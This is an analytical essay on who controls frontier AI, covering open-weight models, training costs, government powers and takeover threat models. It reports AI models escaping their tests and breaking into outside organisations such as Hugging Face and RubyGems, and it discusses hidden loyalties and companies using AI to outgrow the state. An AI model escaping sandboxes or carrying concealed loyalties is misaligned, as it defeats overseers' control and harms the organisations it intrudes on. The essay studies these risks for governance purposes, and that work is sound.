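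The $5.6 million can't be compared directly with Konwinski's "billions" for a new frontier model, because it covers only the final training run and his figure covers everything. A fairer comparison would be with the cost of another model's final run. That would still leave out most of the expense of working at the frontier, since Epoch AI found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments.

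The figure is still a useful estimate of the cost of repeating a known training method on rented chips. DeepSeek published much of its method, so another skilled team could train a similar model without paying for all the experiments again. The team would own a model as good as DeepSeek's from 2024 but have little say over frontier development.

### Learning from a stronger model

Falling costs alone don't explain how quickly followers catch up. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5, from August 2025, took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴, less than a tenth as much, and scored almost as well (148.2 against 150.0) less than six months later. At a 3.6-fold reduction a year, a saving that large should take almost two years. Epoch AI calls its GPT-5 estimate speculative, and Kimi may have done better on benchmarks than in ordinary use, but the difference between six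 months and two years is large enough to need another explanation.

One is distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model, the "teacher", and collects the answers, sometimes with the reasoning behind them. It discards the bad answers and trains its own model, the "student", to give similar ones. The teacher's developer may have spent heavily on trial and error before its model could solve a hard problem, whereas the student is trained on a worked solution from the start.

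Distillation still requires a good base model, and the student mostly learns what the teacher can already do. The teacher's owner can make copying harder by hiding the model's reasoning, limiting the number of requests or closing suspicious accounts. Leading developers generally forbid customers to train competing models on their models' answers, though they can't easily spot every customer who does.

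Outsiders can't tell how much distillation helps open-weight developers catch up, though Buck suspects it plays a part. If it helps a lot, these developers depend on decisions made at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a closed developer keeps its best model in-house, they can't distill it, so the lag could grow.

### Why the richest developers can stay ahead

Pilz and colleagues argue that cheaper training has two effects. The *access effect* lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the *performance effect* lets every developer, including those already ahead, reach a higher level with the same money.

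A made-up example shows how the two work together. Suppose a small developer spends $10 million on training and a rich one spends $1 billion, while training efficiency triples every year. Effective compute is spending in millions of dollars multiplied by efficiency. A certain capability needs 500 units of effective compute, so at first only the rich developer can afford it.

| Year | Cost of the capability | Small developer's effective compute | Rich developer, same budget | Rich developer, budget doubling yearly |
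|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $500 million | 10 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | $167 million | 30 | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 2 | $56 million | 90 | 9,000 | 36,000 |
| 3 | $19 million | 270 | 27,000 | 216,000 |
| 4 | $6 million | 810 | 81,000 | 1,296,000 |

The small developer gets the capability after about three and a half years, but by then the rich one has moved far beyond it. If both budgets stay fixed, the rich developer always has 100 times as much effective compute. If its budget doubles every year, the ratio grows to 1,600 by year 4. The small developer needs 4.2 years to match the rich one's starting level, but 4.8 years to match the level it reaches a year later. OpenAI's computing capacity, measured in gigawatts of power, has grown faster than that, roughly tripling in both 2024 and 2025.

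Moonshot and Z.ai trail the leading developers by months instead of years because the gap in wealth is much smaller than 100-fold, and because they can learn from published research and probably from other developers' models.

A brief from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy (2026) reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. It argues that each extra dollar of training compute improves a model by less than the one before, so "meek" models with modest budgets will approach the best ones. If so, rules that control AI by restricting large amounts of compute will become less effective.

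The two arguments can both be right, depending on the task. Suppose a model's chance of a mistake at each step of a task is one divided by the square root of its effective compute. At the start, the small developer's model makes a mistake at 32% of steps and the rich developer's at 3.2%, a difference of 28 percentage points. After four years with fixed budgets, the rates are 3.5% and 0.35%, a difference of about three points. A user who asks single questions would hardly notice that difference. But on a task of 100 steps, where one mistake ruins the result, the small developer's model succeeds about 3% of the time and the rich developer's about 70%.

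The formula is invented, but Amazon's results follow a similar pattern, in which K3.1 Pro is level on DeepSWE but far behind on very long tasks. Pilz and colleagues make a related point that extra spending brings little gain on tasks with a ceiling, such as reading handwritten digits, which programs have done with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s. In trading or lawsuits, where AI systems may compete directly, even a small advantage can be worth a lot. Interconnects, a newsletter about open models, argues that closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up.

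Developers with more compute may also gain more from the same idea. Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, distinguish improvements that help at any scale from those that help far more with a lot of compute. Epoch AI's article on the subject gives the transformer, the design behind nearly all language models, as an example of the second kind, with a 10- to 50-fold gain at large scale. Some such improvements do nothing for a small model or make it worse. A small developer could read about one, test it on a small model and wrongly conclude that it doesn't work.

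Leading developers also keep some improvements to themselves. METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss has recently fallen about seven times faster than before, which suggests a large gain. Outsiders can't copy whatever caused it until someone explains or rediscovers it.

### Openness as a company's choice

A developer that releases weights can stop doing so with its next model. Meta was the best-known supporter of open weights, and its Llama 3.1 405B was among the strongest open models of 2024. But Epoch AI's data list Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026, as available only through Meta's own service. Amazon's December comparison includes a "Muse Spark Open" among the open-weight models, so Meta seems to have released the weights of a version later. On Amazon's private coding test, Muse Spark Open scored 28.1 and Ergo 65.4. People who built on Llama can keep their copies, but they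 had no say in whether Meta would keep releasing the weights of its best models.

Amazon, by contrast, moved from closed models to an open one. It had sold its own closed models since 2023 with modest results, and growing competition from open models pushed it to open its new one, according to Caixin's *亚马逊发布1.1万亿参数开源模型 称比Kimi K3更有性价比* (2026). Amazon says it did so because its customers wanted control. Both may be true. A developer whose closed model isn't winning customers loses little by opening it.

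OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and the closed GPT-5 two days later. GPT-5 scored about nine points higher on Epoch AI's general index, a gap equal to roughly eight months of progress at the frontier's usual pace. Alibaba also releases the weights of some Qwen models and offers others, such as Qwen3-Max, only through its own service.

Z.ai's handling of GLM-5.3 shows how much the timing of an open-weight release depends on one company. In August 2026 Z.ai delayed releasing the weights while it finished safety work, Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Meanwhile, Axios reported, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, much as Anthropic had done with Mythos Preview. The weights were public by mid-September. Z.ai's leaders decided when to end the delay, and they could not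 reverse the release afterward.

More companies make such choices than there are at the closed frontier, since Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Amazon and several others release strong open models. Interconnects finds that users still concentrate on a few of them. Most of the leading ones are Chinese, and Chinese models accounted for about two thirds of activity on OpenRouter in July.

China's government could therefore affect the supply for everyone. On 16 October 2026 it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of them involving models, agents and computing clusters, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not foreigners' use of a model through a website or app. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licences for open-source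 exports. ChinaTalk reported in *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* that companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect.

The draft doesn't end open releases, and the commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. But a model isn't public until it's released, so its developer might need a licence, even if a simple one, before sharing it. Both officials in Beijing and the developers' executives would then have a say in whether the most capable open-weight models are released.

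### Somebody still has to run the model

Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they take up 1.1 terabytes, so holding them in memory takes at least 14 Nvidia H100 chips, which have 80 gigabytes each. Few individuals or small companies own that much hardware. Most would use a hosting company, which sets the price, decides whom to serve and may add its own filters against misuse.

Epoch AI reported in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card catch up with frontier models within a year. A user who is content with last year's AI can therefore avoid depending on the companies that host models as well as those that develop them.

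Moonshot had the opposite problem in July 2026, with a strong model and too few chips. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after it introduced Kimi K3, because demand had exceeded its compute. It still planned to release the weights. Once it did, companies with spare chips could run K3 for customers that Moonshot couldn't serve.

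This shifts some power from developers to the owners of chips. It doesn't spread power very far, because by Akimitsu's figures, chips and the machines for making them come from many fewer companies than models do. Akimitsu also cites Widder and colleagues, who argue that talk of "open" models hides the concentration of the compute behind them.

Chinese developers are particularly short of computing power. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* put Huawei's site in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI data centres, at about 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more power for the same work. Comparing two sites doesn't measure the whole gap between the countries, but it suggests that the companies behind the best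 open-weight models would struggle to match the training runs that the largest American sites can support.

### Which decisions spread

Gahntz, a senior fellow at Mozilla, argues in *Who Wins AI?* (2026) that how far open models and cheap training spread power depends on two things nobody can yet predict: how easily customers can swap one model for another, and how much money it takes to build a competitive one. Gahntz combines these into four possible futures for the AI market.

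| Future | Can customers swap models? | Money needed to build one | Who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Little | Companies that make applications and reach customers |
| Brent Crude AI | Yes | A lot | Owners of infrastructure |
| Specialized Frontiers | No, in specialist fields | Little | Companies with special data and ties to an industry |
| Big AI | No | A lot | The few developers with enormous budgets |

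Of the four scenarios, Gahntz thinks only Big AI would justify the frontier developers' high valuations. But all four carry a risk of too much concentration in some part of the industry, and chip and compute suppliers do well in every one.

On the evidence so far, the market is between Brent Crude AI and Big AI. Building a leading model still costs billions, and K3.1 Pro can replace a closed model for many coding tasks but not for the longest ones. In both scenarios, only a handful of companies could afford to push the frontier. Under Generic AI, many more developers would come close to the frontier, and under Specialized Frontiers, different companies could lead in fields such as law or chip design. These last two scenarios would require a much lower cost of entry than today's.

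Under all four, an open release lets many people decide what data a model sees, what they train it to do, which safeguards they keep and when they stop using it. A hospital can keep using a model that its developer would have retired, and a criminal can remove a safeguard without the developer being able to repair it. But the developer still decides when to train its next model, how to test it and whether to share it.

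Companies close behind the leaders do affect one decision at the frontier, which is how long the leaders can wait before training new models. If every closed developer stopped training new models, Moonshot could catch up in about three months on Raschka's measure, provided it kept up its pace. It might not keep up that pace without stronger models to learn from. But executives at OpenAI or Anthropic who are considering a long pause have to allow for the possibility that Moonshot would catch up and then release its model openly.

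## What governments can decide, and whose power that adds to

A government can make every frontier developer within its borders pause, while an executive can pause only their own company. Officials are therefore the people best placed to overrule the insiders at these developers. But the decision may rest with only a few officials. Giving a regulator a veto that can be challenged in court adds people who can say no, whereas a president who settles the question privately with a few chief executives mostly moves the decision to another small group.

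The table shows what officials in three jurisdictions can do to a frontier developer.

| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Federal testers need the developer's agreement | The Commission can demand information and evaluate models | Officials review public services before launch |
| Delay | No general power, though two states can enforce conditions on OpenAI | No advance approval, but the Commission can step in over risks | A public service must register first |
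| Fine | State penalties for breaking disclosure laws | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, under several laws |
| Restrict sale | Export controls, and bans on government purchases | Restriction, withdrawal or recall | Suspension of services, with wider export controls in draft |
| Requisition | The president can put government orders first, with untested reach over AI models | No such power in the AI Act | Companies must assist state intelligence work |

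### American powers over developers

Congress has not passed a law requiring developers to get permission before training or releasing a model. Testers at the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine unreleased models under voluntary agreements with developers. The center's predecessor signed the first such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The testers can report a dangerous flaw, but a developer that disagrees can release the model anyway.

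The federal government briefly had more control over AI developers. In October 2023 President Joe Biden invoked the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president direct industry for national defence. His order made developers report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations and the results of their safety tests. Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term, and Congress didn't vote on either decision.

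States have filled some of the gap with disclosure laws, but the penalties are small. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, about seven minutes of revenue at Anthropic's October run rate. The attorneys general of California and Delaware have more power over OpenAI, through the conditions they set on its conversion. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Each successful challenge would take away some state officials' power to say no to AI companies, without giving that power to federal officials.

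### The accord of 29 September

The agreement that company heads signed at the White House on 29 September 2026 has no legal force. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that Trump called it "morally binding" and that six executives signed it with him: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of SpaceX. Each company would strengthen its internal controls, hire an outside auditor to test them, and have a committee of its board read the auditor's reports. Some of the companies were already doing part of this.

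Trump likened the accord to a constitution and said, "The biggest people in the world signed that," according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump, tech moguls, release AI deal following White House luncheon*. A constitution normally gives people who had no part in writing it some way to enforce it, but nobody could sue a company under this accord for dismissing an unwelcome auditor.

The accord's main safeguard, the committee of directors, is stronger at Anthropic than at Meta or SpaceX. At Anthropic, an auditor could warn directors whom Amodei can't remove, but Zuckerberg controls Meta's board and Musk controls SpaceX's.

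Trump also suggested naming about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", and said he would consult the industry before choosing someone to oversee the accord. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) describes the group as a ten-person board. Its members could learn a lot that outsiders don't know, but if the president appoints all of them and can dismiss them, they can stop a company only while he agrees with them.

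On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", according to the Washington Examiner (October 2026). Its leader, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence, so he can draw on classified information that no private auditor has. But the president can fire him at will, so the task force doesn't add an independent veto.

The president's own view has changed more than once. On the day of the accord, Trump promised that the government wouldn't limit AI or support calls for "guardrails". In early November, Reuters reported him saying that he didn't mind guardrails if they left the United States well placed against China. Later that month, Bloomberg reported that he opposed any robust regulation. A developer can reasonably expect the federal position to change within a few weeks.

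Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that the accord tries to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including on safety. Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, thought that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. The accord's text allows that Congress may later turn its steps into law. Until then, the companies choose how thoroughly to carry them out.

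### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The clearest test of what Washington can do to an unwilling developer came earlier in 2026, in a dispute over military use. The Pentagon wanted its AI suppliers to accept any lawful use of their models. Anthropic, whose Claude models were already in use on classified networks, refused to drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that choose and attack targets without a human involved.

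Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, or to label Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", which would push military contractors to stop using its products. Amodei replied that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label. OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours.

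Anthropic sued in March, and on the 26th a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation under a different procurement law. Both rulings were provisional. Seven months after the president imposed the ban, Amodei signed the accord with him at the White House.

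Anthropic argued that its limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons protected citizens from the misuse of state power. The Pentagon argued that elected leaders, not a company, should decide how the military works. Both have a point, and both were asking the public to trust a small group. Congress could have written the limits into law, but it had no vote in the dispute.

The episode also shows how the effect of a refusal depends on the number of developers. The Pentagon lost time and a good model when Anthropic refused, but it had another supplier the same day. If Anthropic had been the only company able to build such a model, its two limits would have been far more effective, and the government would have had a stronger reason to take control of the company. Hegseth never carried out his February threat to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic, so courts haven't had to decide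 whether the law can make a developer change a model as well as deliver it sooner.

### What Brussels can do

The European Commission has much more explicit powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the EU market and fine their developers, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). It can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). These powers come from the AI Act, which the European Parliament passed in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46 and member governments then approved.

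The Act bases its maximum fine of 3% on the previous financial year's turnover, so a fast-growing company risks a smaller share of its current revenue. If Anthropic's revenue were $45 billion in 2026 and $100 billion in 2027, the largest possible fine in 2027 would be $1.35 billion, or 1.35% of that year's revenue. That is about 2% of what the company owes for computing in the year after September 2026. For Google's parent, Alphabet, whose revenue passed $400 billion in 2025, the limit is around $12 billion.

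Losing the European market would hurt a developer more, but a regulator can find it hard to apply this power. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a developer could say it had fixed the problem, or had shut the model down and moved to another. When the leading model changes every few weeks, the one under investigation may be obsolete before the Commission decides what to do. Pandit would prefer rules that prevent the next incident, such as one that cuts a model off from the internet until its developer has solved its safety problems.

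The Commission also has few people to use these powers. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff in July, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The first formal requests for information went to more than 30 developers, roughly one for each member of the unit. Brando Benifei, who led the Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission has the legal powers but must give its AI Office, which enforces these rules, more political support, money and technical expertise.

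The requests covered security, outside testing and how developers monitor the use of their models. The security questions included whether models run in environments they can't break out of (Constantin 2026, *'AI must remain under human direction'*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged them insufficient. Both companies had disclosed that their models escaped from tests and broke into outside organisations, Hugging Face in OpenAI's case and three others in Anthropic's.

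Press reports have sometimes overstated how far the EU's legal action has gone. In October, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described the EU as investigating both companies. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a December Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing formal proceedings, which could open that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. It had not opened a formal investigation by 6 December, and it may never fine anyone over these incidents.

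### Does European law cover a model in testing?

The companies' best defence is that the AI Act doesn't apply, because it exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer puts it on the market. Lawyers quoted by Euronews argue that the escapes fall outside the Act because they happened during tests. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, describes the Act as product legislation, built around the moment when somebody places a product on the market. On that reading, the Act wouldn't cover a model that never goes on the market, even if it breaks into a real company.

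The Commission reads its powers more broadly. It told Soares that developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, including loss of control, from the start of the large pretraining run until the model is retired. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the escapes could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The offence would then be poor risk management rather than the release of a dangerous product.

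The Act's wording supports both sides. The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which seems to describe an agent loose on the internet. But the Act defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data, and an agent that breaks out by accident isn't part of such a trial. The Commission's argument is stronger if the escaped model was an early version of one that the developer already sells or soon will, and weaker for a research model never meant for the public, such as one of the two that attacked Hugging Face.

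The outcome matters because the fewest people make the decisions about internal use. Under the narrow reading, a developer can train a model and use it to build the next one without ever answering to the Commission, as long as it keeps the model in-house. Under the broad reading, European officials gain a say from the first day of a large training run. A company that contests a fine can take the question to the EU's Court of Justice, which would make the final decision.

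Even on the broad reading, the Commission couldn't physically stop a training run in Tennessee. Its influence depends on developers wanting European customers and reporting what happened. In May, OpenAI models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software written in the Ruby programming language. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI didn't file the incident report the Act required.

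The European Commission does add people who can say no and who don't answer to the companies or the American president. Its leaders are also tempted by the quicker method of talking directly with the companies. After Amodei called in September for slower AI development, with support from Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's head Demis Hassabis, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said she would bring the leading developers together to discuss how to "pace" the technology.

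### China's hold over its developers

Chinese officials can stop a product before its launch. Under rules in force since August 2023, a company that offers generative AI to the public in mainland China must assess the service's security and, if the service could influence public opinion, register it with the authorities. A company whose application stalls can't legally open its service to the Chinese public. The Cyberspace Administration of China reported that 302 services had registered by the end of 2024.

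China's main AI rules do not cover models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the mainland public. Europe's rules have the same gap if read narrowly, although they aim at safety, while China's aim mostly at controlling what people read. China's draft export controls would also give the government a say over some models going abroad.

Officials also have older powers that aren't specific to AI. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, an affiliate of Alibaba, two days before trading was due to begin and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, criticised them in a speech. In April 2021 they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan, equal to 4% of its 2019 domestic sales, for abusing its market power. Alibaba now builds frontier models, and its managers know how the government treated the two companies after that dispute.

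A 2017 law requires Chinese organisations and citizens to help with national intelligence work. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid travelling to the United States. A state-backed investor also has the right to name a director at one of ByteDance's subsidiaries.

All this shows that officials could intervene, but there is little public evidence of how often they decide the timing of a frontier model's training or what the developer trains it to do. Chinese developers release their models on different schedules and with different licences, which looks more like commercial choice than central direction. But an order from Beijing would probably stay secret, so the lack of public evidence is only a weak reason to think that officials don't give such orders.

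Officials in China therefore add a veto, but few people who can question how they use it. Anthropic could sue an angry government and win a first ruling within weeks. A Chinese developer has no realistic way to do the same, and its founder would have good reason not to try.

### Deals, laws and courts

The main advantage of deals is speed. EU officials gained their powers over general-purpose models more than five years after the European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. In that time the industry went from GPT-3 to agents that break out of their tests. Trump and the executives could agree on audits at one lunch. In the week before the accord, China and the United States also agreed on a channel for handling AI incidents during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington.

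But a deal lasts only as long as the people who made it want it to. Trump said of cooperating with China, "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading." If he or Xi stops answering the other's calls about incidents, no court will make him resume. By contrast, repealing the duties in the EU's AI Act would take a new law, backed by a majority in the European Parliament and most member governments.

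Laws involve more people in writing the rules than in applying them. Hundreds of legislators decided that developers must reduce systemic risks, but left a small office to judge what counts as enough. For outsiders, a law is still better than a private deal, because the duty is public and a journalist or rival company can cite it when the office does nothing.

Courts add decision-makers who are independent of both sides, but judges can't start a case themselves. Someone with a legal interest has to know what happened and be willing to sue. Anthropic was in that position in its dispute with the Pentagon. A member of the public who might be harmed by a secret model is not, so courts protect companies against governments better than they protect the public against companies.

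### One joint project

Some people want the government to take part in frontier AI development. In November 2024 the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly everything. The slowdown ending of the scenario *AI 2027* includes a version of this. The president uses the Defense Production Act to close the trailing companies' projects and move most of their compute to the leading company, OpenBrain, whose share of the world's AI compute rises from 20% to 50%.

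The safety case for merging projects is partly arithmetic. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous model is safe to release, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them goes ahead is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%.

A single project with the same judgement has a 10% chance. With no domestic competitor to hurry it, it might also judge more carefully. Real developers read each other's research and watch each other's releases, so they aren't independent and the true benefit is smaller than this sum suggests.

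But with a single project, no other project could counterbalance a mistake or an abuse inside it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) identifies three ways in which AI could help a small group seize power: an AI workforce loyal to an institution's leaders, hidden loyalties that testers can't easily detect, and exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. A single project might make hidden loyalties less likely, because a government could put its own inspectors inside, but it would create exclusive access by design.

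A joint project adds a veto if the company and the government must both agree before it trains or deploys a model. If the government instead takes over the company and the president directs it, several separate vetoes become one. A joint committee can also start with separate vetoes and end up with one, for example if the president can replace its members. In *AI 2027*, every member of the slowdown committee has a veto over the AI's goals.

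International partners might make capture harder. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* compares a private company, a project led by one government, and a consortium of governments. It predicts that the leading project will be more powerful relative to the rest of the world if AI progress is faster, lasts longer and relies less on outside parties. A consortium includes more governments, but they have to agree, which could be hard during a race.

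Dickens (2026), in *On Democratizing ASI to Preserve Civil Liberties*, warns against confusing democratic control of AI with control by a democratic government. An elected president who alone commanded superintelligence would no longer need voters, so their freedoms would last only as long as the president allowed. Dickens prefers a gradual process that gives people their own AI systems while keeping power balanced, but accepts that more competitors would increase the danger of catastrophe.

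Rose Hadshar, one of the researchers behind *AI-Enabled Coups*, proposed a more limited step when speaking to Qureshi on a podcast recorded in December 2025. Hadshar suggested ensuring that several branches of government have access to the best AI systems, so that Congress and the courts could check the executive branch using AI as good as the president's. This would keep the existing separation of powers working without merging or breaking up the companies.

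### The estimate of 23%

In November 2026 the research organisation Forethought published *Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026), which tries to estimate how likely these dangers are. It puts the chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future at about 23%. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that somebody solves the alignment problem, so that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend.

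Heads of government are involved in most of this risk. The two largest routes are an autocracy overtaking the democracies in AI, and a democratic head of government joining forces with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8%, a little over a third of the total. Their share is smaller because a company would have to get past its own government, which can notice the company becoming too powerful and has the means to stop it.

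Trying to block one of the two largest routes could easily make the other more likely. To keep an autocracy from overtaking them, democracies might concentrate their best researchers and chips in one project and move fast. But that would also bring a president and a leading company together, with fewer rivals and critics able to object.

nonplus is open about how rough the numbers are. They mix gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs are more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Breaking a guess into parts helps readers see where they disagree, but it doesn't make the parts more accurate. Take a route that needs four things to happen, each with a 50% chance given the ones before. Its probability is 6%. If each chance is 60%, it is 13%, so a change of ten points in each guess doubles the answer.

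The 23% estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that alignment is solved when it does. If, for example, superintelligence has an 80% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 50% chance of being solved when it does, the overall chance of reaching this outcome with solved alignment is 0.8 × 0.5 × 23%, or about 9%. The estimate leaves out futures where alignment fails, in which the main danger may be that no people are in control at all.

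The limit of 25 people is unrelated to the 24 who hold decisive control rights over five American developers, since those 24 couldn't act as one group. The ranking is more useful than the exact percentage because it depends on one argument that people can check, about whether a government could see a company becoming too powerful and stop it.

The forum post *new 80k problem profile extreme power concentration* reports that some researchers worry more about the head of an AI company and others more about a head of state. The dispute over military use supports the view that a government has the means, because Washington acted against Anthropic within days of a refusal. But Washington knew about that refusal, and officials are much less likely to know about a model that a company uses only in-house. Government testers see such a model only if the company agrees.

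### Could a company outgrow the state?

Cotra argues that a company might escape its government's control if AI speeds up AI research enough. She reasons that once AI can find flaws in any software, run fraud on a huge scale or direct weapons, people will need equally good AI to defend themselves. If one company's AI is far better than everyone else's, the police and the army will need to buy it, and we might then have to "rely entirely on *Claude* to protect ourselves from Claude."

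From there the company has two ways to gain power. It could sell the government large numbers of AI workers trained to be loyal to the company or its chief executive. Or it could keep its best AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threaten the US military.

Today's companies are very far from that position. According to 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration*, no company earns even 1% of the world's income and no country earns more than a quarter. In a world economy of about $120 trillion, 1% is $1.2 trillion a year, about ten times what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together. But Cotra's argument depends on a company having a lead of a few months when a few months matter as much as years do now, not on it becoming rich first.

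Cotra and Forethought's estimate differ mostly on how fast and how secret a takeoff would be. In a slow takeoff, a company's growing power would show up in its sales, customers and hiring, and the government could act long before it depended on one supplier. In a fast one inside the company, officials might notice only when they had no better AI to turn to. Neither argument includes much evidence on how fast a takeoff will be.

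One of Cotra's remedies is to make companies sell any model they use internally. Under that rule, Anthropic couldn't have limited Claude Mythos Preview to its own staff and a few security partners, so customers with bad intentions would have got a powerful hacking tool sooner. The rule would give people more protection from the company but less from its customers.

The other remedy is to make companies train their models to obey the law rather than the company, with internal controls that stop the chief executive or anyone else from secretly training them differently. This avoids releasing dangerous models, but it relies more on the law being good. If a government rewrote the law to suit itself, a law-abiding AI would help enforce the new law. A reader called Linch, replying to Cotra, thought it much more likely that the state would partly or fully take over the companies, and that the executive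 branch would then control what models are trained to value and when they are released.

Both of Cotra's remedies need a third party to check that companies comply. The September accord provides for auditors. But if a company's chief executive can replace its directors, an auditor who found a model secretly loyal to the chief executive would be reporting to directors who owe the chief executive their seats.
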